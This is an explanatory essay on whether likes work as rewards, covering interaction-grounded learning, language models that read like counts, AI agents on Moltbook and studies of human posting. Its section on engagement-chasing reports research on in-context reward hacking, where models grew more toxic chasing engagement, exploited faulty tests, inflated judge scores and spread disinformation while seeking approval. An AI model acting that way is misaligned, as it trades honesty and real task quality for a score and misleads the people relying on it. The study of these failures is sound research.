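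Interaction-grounded learning drops the usual assumption that the agent can see its reward. The agent observes a context x, such as a user and their history, picks an action a, and receives feedback y, such as a click, a reply or silence. The reward r is latent, and here it is how much the user enjoyed the post. The agent has to infer r from y while also learning which actions produce reward. As on de Font-Reaulx's account, the click is evidence of the reward rather than the reward itself.

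This is impossible without further assumptions, as *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) points out. If feedback could depend on anything at all, any pattern of clicks would be compatible with any pattern of enjoyment. Researchers have tried three restrictions:

| Version | Assumption | What feedback depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | P(y given x, a, r) = P(y given r) | Enjoyment alone |
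| Action-dependent | P(y given x, a, r) = P(y given a, r) | Enjoyment and the post |
| Personalised | P(y given x, a, r) = P(y given x, r) | Enjoyment and the user |

The original version would require Ana and Ben to reply for the same reasons. The personalised version lets them differ, but assumes that a post's content affects Ben's chance of replying only through whether he enjoys it. Suppose the feed shows him posts at random and he replies to 25% of those about politics and 10% of those about bread. If the assumption holds, he must enjoy one kind more often than the other. Using the earlier reply rates for posts he does and doesn't enjoy, he enjoys 20% of the political posts and 80% of the bread posts.

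A real agent wouldn't have those reply rates at the start. It could use Ben's replies to separate the two kinds of post, but not to tell which kind he prefers, so it needs more information. One option is to assume that people enjoy only a small share of randomly chosen posts. Recommenders also need at least three levels of latent reward, for instance to tell a displeased user from an indifferent one.

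The 2022 work tested its personalised method in simulations and on data from a real product, and found that it could learn what feedback meant for different users. The 2024 paper proved the first guarantee for the personalised problem. It used a different measure of success, regret, which is the total latent reward an agent loses compared with the best available policy. The paper gives algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of choices. If regret grew with the square root of that number, for example, the agent would lose 100 over 10,000 choices and 1,000 over a million, so its average loss per choice would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

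The guarantee holds only if likes depend solely on the user's enjoyment, which is not true of many likes. Someone may like every photograph her sister posts, however dull, and ignore equally dull ones from strangers. Her likes then depend on who posted the photograph as well as on her enjoyment, so the method could overestimate how much she enjoys her sister's photographs.

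## A language model that reads its like counts without being trained on them

A language model can read the likes on its own posts, much as X's ranking model takes a reader's recent likes as an input. Suppose the baker lets a language model run her account. It posts about a rye loaf, and she adds "this post got 120 likes" to its prompt, the text it reads before it writes. Its next post is also about rye. The likes may well have influenced that choice, although nobody has trained the model on them.

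### The same 120 likes in an update and in a prompt

Suppose the model is equally likely to post about bread or cake. It posts about bread and gets 120 likes. Engineers could use 120 as the reward in the simplified version of Cobot's learning rule. With a learning rate of 0.01, bread's weight would rise by 0.01 × 120 × 0.5 = 0.6 and cake's would fall by 0.6, which raises the chance of another bread post from 50% to 77%. With 240 likes, the chance would have risen to 92%. The model never has to read the like count, and it will still favour bread next month if nobody trains it further.

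In the prompt, the same number is a piece of text. The model picks its next post, a, with probability

π_θ(a | q, C)

where θ stands for the weights, q for the task and C for the context, meaning the earlier posts and counts in the prompt. The 120 likes change C and leave θ alone. No rule converts them into a step of a certain size, or even in a certain direction. Depending on what it learned about likes in its earlier training, the model might write more about bread or decide that its followers have had enough rye for one week. It can also discount likes that it learns came from a click farm, which the update rule can't. If the baker deletes the line, the chance of bread goes back to 50%.

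On the textbook view, the count in the prompt is an observation, even if the baker tells the model to get as many likes as it can. The model would still have to work out what to do about it.

### Chasing engagement with fixed weights

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues showed that a language model can pursue engagement without being trained on it. Their model had its earlier tweets in its prompt and rewrote them to be more engaging, which raised both engagement and toxicity. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, which *COBALT* (2026) describes as exploiting vague or noisy feedback without any change to the weights.

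Newer models have the same weakness as the now outdated models of 2024. *COBALT* gave recent models coding tasks with some faulty test cases. The models could only revise their code in response to the results, not alter the tests, and they still showed considerable reward hacking. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced some of it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a similar problem. When one model repeatedly judges another's work, the judge's score can keep rising while the true quality falls.

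El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that optimising models for an audience's approval in simulated social media raised engagement by 7.5% but disinformation by 188.6%, even when the models had instructions to be truthful. The result concerns optimising for approval in general, so it doesn't show how much harm a count in a prompt would do by itself.

Engagement can also rise without the model reading any counts. The baker could have it write five posts and publish the one she expects to do best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing the weights, selecting among outputs and revising the prompt as ways to raise a score. The behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring goes wrong. The three can't be ranked by risk solely on how far they move the model from its starting point, so keeping the weights fixed doesn't guarantee safety.

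Pan and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether a model learns from its like counts. If someone repeatedly asks a model for a more engaging tweet, it might become more provocative regardless of the counts.

### The case for calling the count a reward

In-context reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning that happens through the prompt while the weights stay fixed. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary language models can already do this. Their paper shares its title with the earlier essay about pursuing a single signal.

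GPT-4.1 attempted a hundred puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4). After each attempt, the same model, given a different prompt, rated every step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. The next prompt contained all the earlier attempts, with each rating after the word "Reward". It also contained an instruction that alternated between trying something new and building on the highest-scoring attempts.

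Within 50 attempts, the model solved 90% of the puzzles. Repeated independent attempts solved 49%, even with a perfect checker to pick out any success. Two methods in which the model criticised its own work in words solved 44% and 47%.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the numbers matter. The model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and it was scored on how much of the real wording it recovered. The model kept improving over 200 rounds, while repeated sampling and verbal self-criticism soon stopped helping. It couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so the scores were its main source of information about them.

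Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Attention heads determine which earlier text the model draws on. In 29.1% of the 2,048 combinations of layer and head they examined, attention to an earlier response was significantly correlated with that response's reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

Some models learn during training to use rewards in their input, as did the network in the earlier example that keeps adapting to changing tastes after engineers freeze its weights. Song and colleagues describe work by Laskin and colleagues in which such a model got better at new slot-machine problems where the best arms were the opposite of those in training. Song and colleagues conclude that the network must carry out some kind of reinforcement learning algorithm as it runs.

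A Decision Transformer also takes reward as an input, but uses it as a request for a particular total. It learns from records of actions and the total reward that followed them, then produces the sort of action that goes with the requested total. If the baker asks for 120 likes, it writes a post like those that got about 120, and if she asks for 5, it writes a worse one. The model has no tendency of its own to aim for a higher total.

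I think the best reason to call a count in a prompt a reward is that the agent may include more than the model. Suppose the baker's model saves "rye got 120 likes" in a notes file, and its software adds the file to every later prompt. The weights don't change, but the system made up of the model and its notes now has a lasting preference for rye. If a reward is what changes the learner, the likes could be a reward for that system without being one for the model alone.

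### Flipped, random and missing scores

All of this assumes that the improvement comes from the scores, but it could also come from the attempts in the prompt. Song and colleagues tried removing the reward information. Performance fell when they set every score to 0, but this labels every attempt a failure, which is different from giving no information. Performance also fell when they left the scores out, but they had changed the instructions too, asking the model only for something new.

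Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran a cleaner test. A 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen-3.5-9B, made repeated attempts at programming problems and simulated science experiments, with earlier attempts in its prompt. The scores beside them were true, random, missing or flipped. The flipping rule was

flipped score = highest possible + lowest possible − true score

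If like counts ran from 0 to 120, a post with 120 likes would appear to have none, and a post with 30 would appear to have 90.

All four versions did better than the same model with no earlier attempts in its prompt. Random and missing scores worked about as well as true ones. Flipped scores were slightly worse on the programming problems, but the results were still closer to those with true scores than to those with no earlier attempts.

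Kwon and colleagues then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at 60 programming problems, for 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, true scores brought no improvement over a prompt with no attempts. In another 133, true scores improved on that prompt, but random or flipped scores did at least as well. True scores beat all of these alternatives in only 14 pairs, or 3.9%. That figure probably understates the effect of the scores somewhat, because ties count against true scores, and a model that solves an easy problem every time will tie.

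The researchers also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated its worst and best earlier attempts:

| What the prompt contained | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The scores do affect which attempts the model repeats, and each change is in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. But seeing a failed attempt made the model more likely to repeat it, and a low score undid only a quarter of that increase. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the effect of scores is small, which is fair for failed attempts. For the best attempt, however, adding the true score raised repetition by 1.2 percentage points, more than the 0.7 points from showing the attempt without a score.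 Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect, raising its repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

Shuffling the lines of the attempts, or inserting a random token that broke the code, left performance about the same. Replacing them with attempts at a different problem halved the average score on one programming benchmark, from 0.245 to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues therefore think the model is imitating examples, a well-known ability of language models, and doubt that this is reinforcement learning.

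They didn't test very large models, or models trained specifically to use rewards in a prompt, so the two studies may both be right about the models they used. The tasks also differ in how much a score adds. A model can often judge a piece of code by reading it, but it can't judge how closely its text matches an abstract it has never seen. Likes are probably somewhere in between, because a model knows a lot about what people enjoy in general but little about this baker's followers. If her model improves after reading its counts, she should check whether it improves as much with the counts shuffled before she credits the likes.

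### Upvotes among AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, provides a test outside the laboratory. Language models write and vote on the posts and comments, and people can only watch.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, checked whether agents' posts became more like the ones that had done well. They divided each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts, and picked out the top and bottom 30% of each block by upvotes minus downvotes. They then calculated

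net progress = (change in distance from the bottom posts) − (change in distance from the top posts)

where distance measures difference in meaning, and the change is from the current block to the next. If an agent's next ten posts are 0.03 further from its unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to its popular ones, its net progress is 0.03 − (−0.05) = 0.08.

The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts in each block, so the upvotes had no detectable influence on what agents wrote next.

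Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated the share of its posts that came afterwards. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma, a running total of approval, and about 35% for those in the middle of the karma ranking. They took a share above 50% as a sign that upvotes encourage posting.

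There are simpler explanations for both figures. If the most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of an agent's posts, an agent with three posts will on average have made a third of them after it, and an agent with a hundred will have made nearly half. The lower figure could therefore just mean that those agents posted little. The higher figure could arise if upvotes became scarcer over time, because an agent's most popular post would then tend to be an early one, with most of its posts still to come. Comments did become scarcer. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that the share of posts with any comments fell from 90.1% to 32.0% after 5 February, as the number of posts rose sharply.

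Feng and colleagues also found that 71.0% of 9,214 agents strayed further from their self-descriptions after their most upvoted post. But agents in their data drifted away from their descriptions over time anyway, and they didn't compare either finding with results from shuffled upvotes. Li and colleagues' result is therefore more convincing.

Li and colleagues' study may not reveal much about how language models respond to likes, however, because many agents may never have seen their upvotes. Moltbook's agents regularly download a checklist from the site and follow it. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the checklist had no step for looking at responses to an agent's own posts until about 1 March, after Li and colleagues had finished their study. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that 53.9% of posts got no upvotes and that agents had no lasting memory between sessions, although Li and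 colleagues say they had some.

The agents did respond to text that certainly reached them. The new checklist included an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. It also listed responding to activity on their own posts as the first priority, but Zerhoudi and colleagues had only a few days of data after the change. A proper test would put true upvote counts in some agents' prompts and shuffled counts in others', then compare what they wrote next.

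## People who post and receive likes

Psychologists can't read a person's learning rule the way engineers can read a program's code, so they infer it from what people do. They write a reinforcement learning model of someone who posts, fit it to records of real posts and likes, and check whether it predicts behaviour better than a model in which likes have no effect.

### Posting as lever-pressing

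The best-known model is from Lindström, Bellander and colleagues' *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021). They adapted it from a model of rats in a Skinner box, a cage where an animal can press a lever for food as often as it wants. Instagram users can also post as often as they want. In *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?*, the lead author remarks that time-stamped posts and likes resemble records of lever presses and food.

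The model ignores what people post and predicts only how long they wait before posting again. Posting takes effort, and more of it in quick succession, since a baker who posts three times in a day has to find three loaves worth photographing. Waiting has an opportunity cost, which is the likes she could have been getting in the meantime. The model combines these costs in a prediction error:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

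Here R is the number of likes on her latest post and τ (tau) is the number of days she waited before posting it. C is how much she minds the effort, and R̄ is her running estimate of the net reward she gets per day. Suppose C is 4 and R̄ is 1, and she waits two days and gets ten likes. The effort cost is 4/2 = 2, the opportunity cost is 1 × 2 = 2, and δ is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6, so the post went better than expected.

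A longer wait between posts reduces the effort penalty for posting quickly but increases the reward a user forgoes by waiting. For a given number of likes, the best wait is √(C/R̄), where C sets the size of the effort penalty and R̄ is the user's average reward. The best wait therefore gets shorter as average reward rises. If C is 4, it is two days when R̄ is 1 and one day when R̄ is 4.

The baker doesn't have to work this out. In the model she gets there by trial and error, with two updates after each post:

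R̄ ← R̄ + αδ

P ← P + α(τ − previous τ)δ

P is her policy, and her next wait is drawn at random from a distribution with a mean of e^(P − αR̄) days. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.01, and she waited two days, down from three the time before, and did better than expected. P then falls by 0.06 and R̄ rises by 0.06, which shortens her average wait by about 6%. If she had waited four days and exceeded expectations by the same amount, P would have risen instead.

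R̄ also affects her next wait directly, through the term −αR̄. Lindström and colleagues call this part Pavlovian, because it represents a general change in motivation and doesn't depend on her learning which waits work best.

### A million posts and an experiment with memes

Lindström and colleagues tested the model on 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people. About half of these people used Instagram. The others posted photographs on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where fewer people have a financial motive.

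For each person, the researchers compared the reward model with one in which the average wait never changes. They penalised the reward model for having three adjustable numbers instead of one. It still did better for about 70% of Instagram users, and the results from the forums were similar. Instagram users waited about 18% less between posts, a difference of roughly eight hours, when the model's estimate of their average reward rate was high rather than low. On the forums, the differences were 8%, 16% and 18%.

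Some people hardly responded to likes. When the researchers sorted everyone into four groups by their fitted parameters, one group had low learning rates. A model with a constant wait between posts described this group much better than the learning model did.

These records can't show that likes cause people to post sooner, so the researchers also ran an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 people could post memes as often as they wanted on an imitation social network. Their posts got 0 to 9 likes each in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between people. They waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

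The experiment is better causal evidence than the million posts, because the researchers controlled the likes. But it doesn't show that the likes updated anyone's policy. Participants may have inferred from a high count that the audience wanted more memes, much as a language model can from a count in its prompt. The researchers could have tested this by hiding the likes afterwards, since people who had learned to post faster should have kept doing so for a while.

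The popular comparison between social media and slot machines goes further than this evidence supports. Slot machines pay out after an unpredictable number of plays, which is called a variable-ratio schedule. Likes also arrive unpredictably, but *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and identity, finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms use such a schedule.

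### Adding habit to the model

A model that predicts a constant wait between posts is easy to outperform. The baker might post daily in December and weekly in January because of her workload, and a model whose predictions can change may fit this pattern better than a constant one, even if she never looks at her likes. Lindström and colleagues tried several other models, including one based on how animals forage, but none was a model of habit.

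Georgia Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared seven models on 2,696 Twitter users. (She is not the Turner who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*.) Two of the models described only a constant or gradually changing wait. One was pure habit, two were pure reward learning, and two combined habit with reward learning. In the simpler combined model, the person keeps two running estimates:

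R̂ ← R̂ + α_R(R − R̂)

H ← H + α_H(τ − H)

average next wait = ωH + (1 − ω)C/R̂

R̂ is the number of likes the person expects on a post, H is their usual wait, and ω (omega) is the weight of habit. Suppose the baker expects ten likes, C is 20, her usual wait is one day and ω is 0.6. With reward learning alone, she would wait 20/10 = 2 days. With habit included, she waits 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 days on average. If her next post gets 20 likes and α_R is 0.1, R̂ rises to 11. Her wait under reward learning alone would then be 1.82 days, but her average wait with habit included falls only to 1.33 days if her usual wait stays the same.

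The researchers first explored data from 1,138 users. They then preregistered their analysis, publishing the plan in advance, and repeated it on the other 1,558 users. A combined model fitted best in both samples. The researchers also ran the 2021 model on the second sample, and both combined models fitted better than it did.

They then looked for a pattern that reward learning should produce and habit shouldn't. If a post gets more likes than the ten before it, the next wait should tend to be shorter than the last one. They measured this with a regression coefficient, which should be negative if people learn from likes:

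| Data | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Simulated users without reward learning | about 0 |
| Simulated users with reward learning and habit | −0.011 |
| Real users | −0.031 |
| Simulated users with reward learning alone | −0.050 |

The pattern was stronger in real users than in the best-fitting model, so the model may understate how much people learn from likes. This check wasn't preregistered.

The 2021 result holds in a weaker form. Likes still help to predict when people post, but at least on Twitter, a model with only reward learning is not the best description. Some of the effect attributed to likes in the earlier model may have been repetition. The 70% figure means that reward learning outperforms a model with a constant wait between posts for most Instagram users, not that likes explain most of their posting.

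Georgia Turner and colleagues also found that frequent posters had somewhat higher habit weights, meaning that likes had less influence on when they posted. This doesn't fit the common picture of heavy users posting in pursuit of likes. Younger people and women had slightly lower habit weights than older people and men, so likes had more influence on when they posted.

### When more likes go with fewer posts

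In July 2026, Mirea, Chen and colleagues, in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, reported on over 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users. They didn't fit a learning model. They checked whether people posted more on days after their posts had got more likes than usual, taking into account how much they had posted the day before:

| Dataset | Users | Effect of likes on the next day's posts |
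|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,046 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 601 | 0.006, not clearly different from 0 |
| 3 | 1,089 | −0.017 |

These effects are measured in standard deviations, which describe how much a quantity usually varies. In the first dataset, an increase of one standard deviation in likes went with an increase of 0.03 standard deviations in posts. An average effect of that size accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in how much people post from day to day.

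The study's main purpose was to compare people with and without signs of depression. In all three datasets, the link between likes and posting was more positive for people with more signs of depression, but the differences were also very small, from 0.008 to 0.026.

In the third dataset, more likes went with fewer posts the next day. Mirea and colleagues suggest this is because many people in it got few likes, since the link between likes and next-day posts tended to be more positive for people who got more likes on average. Every dataset included some people with a negative link.

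If a reward is whatever strengthens behaviour, the sign of the link matters. If the negative link in the third dataset is causal, likes would be weak punishers of posting for the average person in that group, even if everyone in it enjoyed them. Psychiatric News' *Individuals With Depression Do Respond to Social Media ‘Likes’* wrongly describes the people with a negative link as cases of negative reinforcement, which would have made them post more.

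A negative link between likes and later posting is less of a problem for the other accounts of reward. A baker who wants about 50 likes a day has less reason to post again once she has them, just as a rat that has eaten enough stops pressing the lever. Likes could still be her goal. Psychologists can allow for this too, but they need to know how many likes she wants and how long she stays satisfied, which daily totals don't show.

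In *Why People Post*, Nitsch, Wertenbroch and Plassmann (2024) studied more than 1.2 million posts by about 3,500 users and found that people posted again sooner after a post that got fewer likes. They think that likes raise people's sense of their current status more than they raise the status people expect to have. Someone whose post does badly is therefore left further below the status they expect, and posts again to close the gap. The researchers conclude that reinforcement can't explain the pattern. This is an initial finding on a conference poster, but it contradicts the prediction that more likes lead to shorter waits between posts.

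The timing of a study can also make an effect appear to go in the wrong direction. People tend to post in bursts, and *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit* (2026) found that activity generally fell after the experimenters intervened, even in the control group. The experimenters had picked people who had just posted, and many of them were about to post less anyway. Anyone who gave the baker extra likes during a burst and compared her posting before and after could easily conclude that the likes had discouraged her.

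### Audiences, topics and the limits of a good fit

A model that learns from likes can fit a person's posting well even if the person doesn't learn from likes. Suppose the baker's shop becomes popular. She gains followers, her loaves get more likes, and she has more customers to post for. The waits between her posts will shorten as her likes increase, even if she never checks the counts. Similarly, during an election, a political commentator has more to write about and readers have more to like. Georgia Turner and colleagues' model treats all posts as the same action, so it can't separate a change of topic from a change in motivation.

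The conflict between their result and Nitsch and colleagues' might also have an explanation that involves no learning at all. Suppose the baker's waits drift slowly around an average of four days, and her followers are more generous when they haven't heard from her for a while:

| Wait before the post | Likes | Average next wait | Change in wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 30 | 5 days | 1 day shorter |
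| 2 days | 10 | 3 days | 1 day longer |

The baker in this example ignores her likes completely. Her post with more likes still comes before a longer wait, which is the pattern Nitsch and colleagues found. That wait is also shorter than the one before it, which Georgia Turner and colleagues took as a sign of reward learning.

Georgia Turner and colleagues acknowledge that likes probably depend on how long people wait between posts, although their model assumes they don't. The dependence could also run the other way, if a platform shows frequent posters to more people. Nitsch and colleagues controlled for many possible confounders, so this may not explain their result, but it does show that the same records can appear to support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers look at the length of the wait or how it changed.

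Even when the model is right, its estimates for individuals may be poor. In *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted the 2021 model to data from 16,613 Instagram users. They first simulated users with known learning rates and checked whether fitting the model recovered those rates. The correlation between the true and estimated rates was only 0.18, so the estimates captured about 3% of the variation between users. Such an estimate is too unreliable to show how sensitive the baker is to likes.

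Averages over large groups are more reliable, because many of the errors cancel out. The researchers could still detect a difference between two simulated groups. Among the real users, adolescents had an average learning rate 44% higher than adults, but individuals varied so much that the two groups overlapped almost completely. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues also point out that adults may respond less to likes because their online audience is smaller and less representative of the people they know.

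These studies also exclude some of the people whose posting might depend most on likes. Lindström and colleagues and da Silva Pinho and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than ten posts, while Georgia Turner and colleagues required at least 80 posts in a year. Mirea and colleagues removed infrequent posters and people who had never received a like. None of these studies would include someone who gave up after three posts because nobody responded, though she would be a good example of likes affecting whether people post.

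Experiments on real platforms avoid many of these problems. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* describes an experiment in which Twitter showed some users' posts to more people, which on average brought those users more engagement. Their responses varied substantially. Because the experiment increased engagement in general, it can't show how much of any response was due to likes rather than replies or shares.

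### Inferring rewards from what people do on Reddit

The models so far assume that likes are the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the reward from behaviour. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this method to Twitter accounts to find the rewards that explain their behaviour.

Das and Lavoie (2014), in *The Effects of Feedback on Human Behavior in Social Media*, applied a reinforcement learning model to 174,783 contributions by 1,696 people on Reddit, a site divided into thousands of communities called subreddits. Each person in the model has a propensity to post in each subreddit, and a reward raises their propensity for the subreddit where they just posted. If a baker has a propensity of 1 for both a bread subreddit and a cake subreddit, she picks each half the time. A reward of 0.5 for a bread post raises that propensity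 to 1.5, and she then picks bread 1.5/2.5 = 60% of the time. The full model also lets old rewards fade and gives about a third of each new reward to the person's original interests.

The researchers didn't decide in advance how much votes and replies were worth. They fitted the weights in

R = A × votes + B × replies + a bonus for posting

where votes and replies are scores from 0 to 1 that compare a contribution with all the others. The model predicted people's next choice of subreddit better than any of the simpler methods they tried. Votes turned out to have a larger weight than replies, perhaps because a reply can be hostile while a high vote score is clear approval.

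The bonus for posting was surprisingly large. People became more likely to return to a subreddit after posting there, whatever response they got. Das and Lavoie couldn't determine whether posting changed people's interests or only revealed a change that had already happened. For example, if a new oven gets the baker interested in sourdough, her first sourdough post will predict more of them without causing them.

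The method also couldn't have detected that votes discourage people, because the researchers required every weight to be zero or more. A negative effect like the one in Mirea and colleagues' third dataset would have appeared as a weight near zero.

The inferred reward depends on what researchers include. Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 662 Reddit users but left votes out. Their model describes each user's situation by features such as whether someone has just agreed or disagreed with them. The user can then start a thread, comment, reply or wait for a reply. The researchers inferred a reward function for each user, derived a policy from it, and sorted the policies into five types.

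One type, with 124 users, mostly posted replies disagreeing with others, especially those who had disagreed with them. These users rarely waited for an answer. A model built on the assumption that everyone wants upvotes might describe them badly, since they may post mainly to argue.

A more basic difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is compatible with any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, such as that people usually but not always choose the actions they value more. As with the reward hypothesis, the inferred reward need not be a signal the person receives, or even something they want. A paid troll's posts may show a consistent pattern that helps to identify the account, but the troll may be working for a salary that is not in the data.

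### Whether a like is rewarding in itself

Like buttons are far too recent for evolution to have made likes rewarding in themselves. A like could still satisfy an inborn taste for approval, or it could be only a secondary reinforcer, which is rewarding because people have learned to associate it with other rewards. Models that predict how long people wait between posts can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because they set the reward, R, equal to the number of likes. A person could post at exactly the same times if each like were only a cue that predicted one unit of approval.

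One way to find out would be to break the connection between likes and approval. If likes are a learned cue, they should gradually lose their effect on the baker once she learns that all of hers came from bots. The experiment with memes doesn't test this, because the people posting were not supposed to know that their likes came from participants who didn't exist.

Da Silva Pinho and colleagues ran an experiment with 92 adolescents and 102 adults. Participants chose memes to post and knew that 40 people had already rated the memes, so the likes expressed little approval of the participants themselves. For seven minutes the memes had 28 to 34 likes each, and for the next seven they had 6 to 18. After the second part, mood fell by an average of 6.0 points on a 100-point scale among adolescents and 2.7 among adults.

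This suggests that like counts can affect people even when they carry little personal approval, perhaps because of associations formed on real social media. But everyone had the popular memes first, so boredom may explain some of the fall. Adolescents seemed to mind the drop in likes more, but the researchers found no sign that it affected the two groups' posting speeds differently.

A like may also matter as evidence of approval, as in de Font-Reaulx's account of reward. Lindström and colleagues found that Instagram users with more followers seemed to get less value from each like, and suggested that these users may have got used to likes. Treating likes as evidence could also explain the finding. Twenty likes from 100 followers are better evidence of approval than 20 from 10,000, so people who treat likes this way should value each one less as their audience grows.

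The meaning people attach to a like count may also affect how much they post. ASU Now (2017) reports an experiment in an online cooking community, where some users got alerts that presented their likes as the number of people they had given cooking inspiration. Compared with a control group, women who got these alerts posted about 6% more and men about 2% more. The wording may have made likes more valuable to people who wanted to help others, though the difference between men and women doesn't by itself show why the alerts worked.

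*Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes a study by Sherman and colleagues as the most direct evidence of how brains respond to likes. Adolescents looked at photographs in a simulated version of Instagram. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in processing rewards, was more active when they saw photographs with many likes than when they saw photographs with few. This result doesn't settle whether likes are rewards in the reinforcement learning sense. It comes from one study of one age group, the response could be inborn or learned, and the study doesn't show that the likes changed what anyone later posted.

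Da Silva Pinho and colleagues scanned 96 Instagram users aged 18 to 24 and looked for links between the sizes of 83 brain regions and the learning rates they had estimated from the users' posts. Several regions, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, helped predict the learning rates. But the analysis was exploratory, and the same kind of estimate had matched the true learning rates poorly in simulations. The participants had also been on Instagram for an average of nearly six years when they were scanned, so researchers can't tell from the scans whether any difference in size came before or after the likes. Nor can they tell from the size of a brain region how it responds when a user receives a like.

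## Dislikes and highlights given to people

In the psychologists' sense, a dislike is a punishment only if it makes its recipient do something less often. Suppose the baker leaves a sarcastic comment about supermarket bread under a news article, and twelve people dislike it. If she then comments less, the dislikes have punished commenting. If she comments as often as before but more politely, they have punished only the sarcasm. If she comments more often to argue with people like those who disliked her comment, the dislikes have reinforced commenting, even if she hated getting them.

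### Downvotes on four news sites

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied readers' comments on CNN, the political site Breitbart, the games site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. Its data covered 42 million comments and 140 million votes, each an upvote (a like) or a downvote (a dislike).

To reduce the votes to one number, the researchers asked 66 online workers how they would feel about different combinations of upvotes and downvotes. The share of upvotes predicted the average answers much better than the number of upvotes did. The researchers therefore counted a comment with at least ten votes as positively evaluated if its share of upvotes was in the top quarter for its site, and as negatively evaluated if it was in the bottom quarter.

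People who get downvotes may write worse comments, so Cheng and colleagues trained a program to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone. They then paired commenters whose comments had almost the same predicted share, but where readers had rated one comment positively and the other negatively. The paired commenters also had similar histories, including how much they had written and how well readers had received it. The researchers found 35,640 such pairs on CNN alone.

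The program scored the downvoted authors' next three comments as worse, while the upvoted authors showed no consistent change. Downvoted authors also became more likely to downvote other people. Downvotes seem to have reinforced commenting, since downvoted authors posted about 30% more often than before, compared with 20% more for upvoted authors and 15% less for authors who got no feedback.

Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that positive feedback does not encourage authors to write more, which seems to conflict with the 20% increase. A randomised experiment also suggests that upvotes do encourage people. Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, studied 12,182 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and gave a random group of them one anonymous upvote each on a recent answer. This made them about 15% more likely than the control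 group to answer again, and the difference lasted at least four months. The upvote had no significant effect on whether they asked questions. One would expect this if it reinforced answering in particular, although they also commented more.

Cheng and colleagues also state in their abstract that authors with no feedback were the most likely to leave. In the analysis, however, the researchers call the comparison group "average", a label they use elsewhere for neutral evaluations, so it is unclear whether these authors got no votes or middling ones. The researchers also could not match authors on how likely they had been to leave beforehand.

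### Problems with the comparison

Many of the "punished" authors had received mostly upvotes. The bottom quarter of comments included some with nearly 73% upvotes on CNN and some with nearly 96% on Breitbart. A Breitbart comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote therefore counted as negatively evaluated. The results may not apply to comments that most readers dislike.

The matching also relies on a program whose predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the real shares of upvotes. A commenter in *How community feedback shapes user behavior*, a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong, explains how the program's errors could have produced the main result. Suppose the baker is in a bad mood and writes four equally poor comments in one evening. The program overrates the first, giving it 0.83, and so pairs it with a better comment by someone else. Readers downvote hers, and the program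 scores her next three correctly, at 0.75. The downvotes seem to have made her write more comments, and worse ones, but she would have written all four anyway. Matching authors on their past records doesn't remove this problem, because those records don't show that she is having a bad evening.

Cheng and colleagues considered whether running arguments explained their results. They thought these couldn't be the whole explanation, because the changes carried over to other articles and different people voted on each of an author's comments. This is a good argument against the idea that authors were feuding with particular people, but a bad mood can also last from one article to the next.

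Readers' behaviour changed as well. On CNN, a downvoted author's later comments under the same article got a share of upvotes that was, on average, 48 percentage points lower than the program predicted from their wording. Some of that gap may be due to the program's error. If the rest is prejudice against the author, the votes depend less on what the author writes, so the author can learn less from them about writing better.

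### Later studies of downvotes

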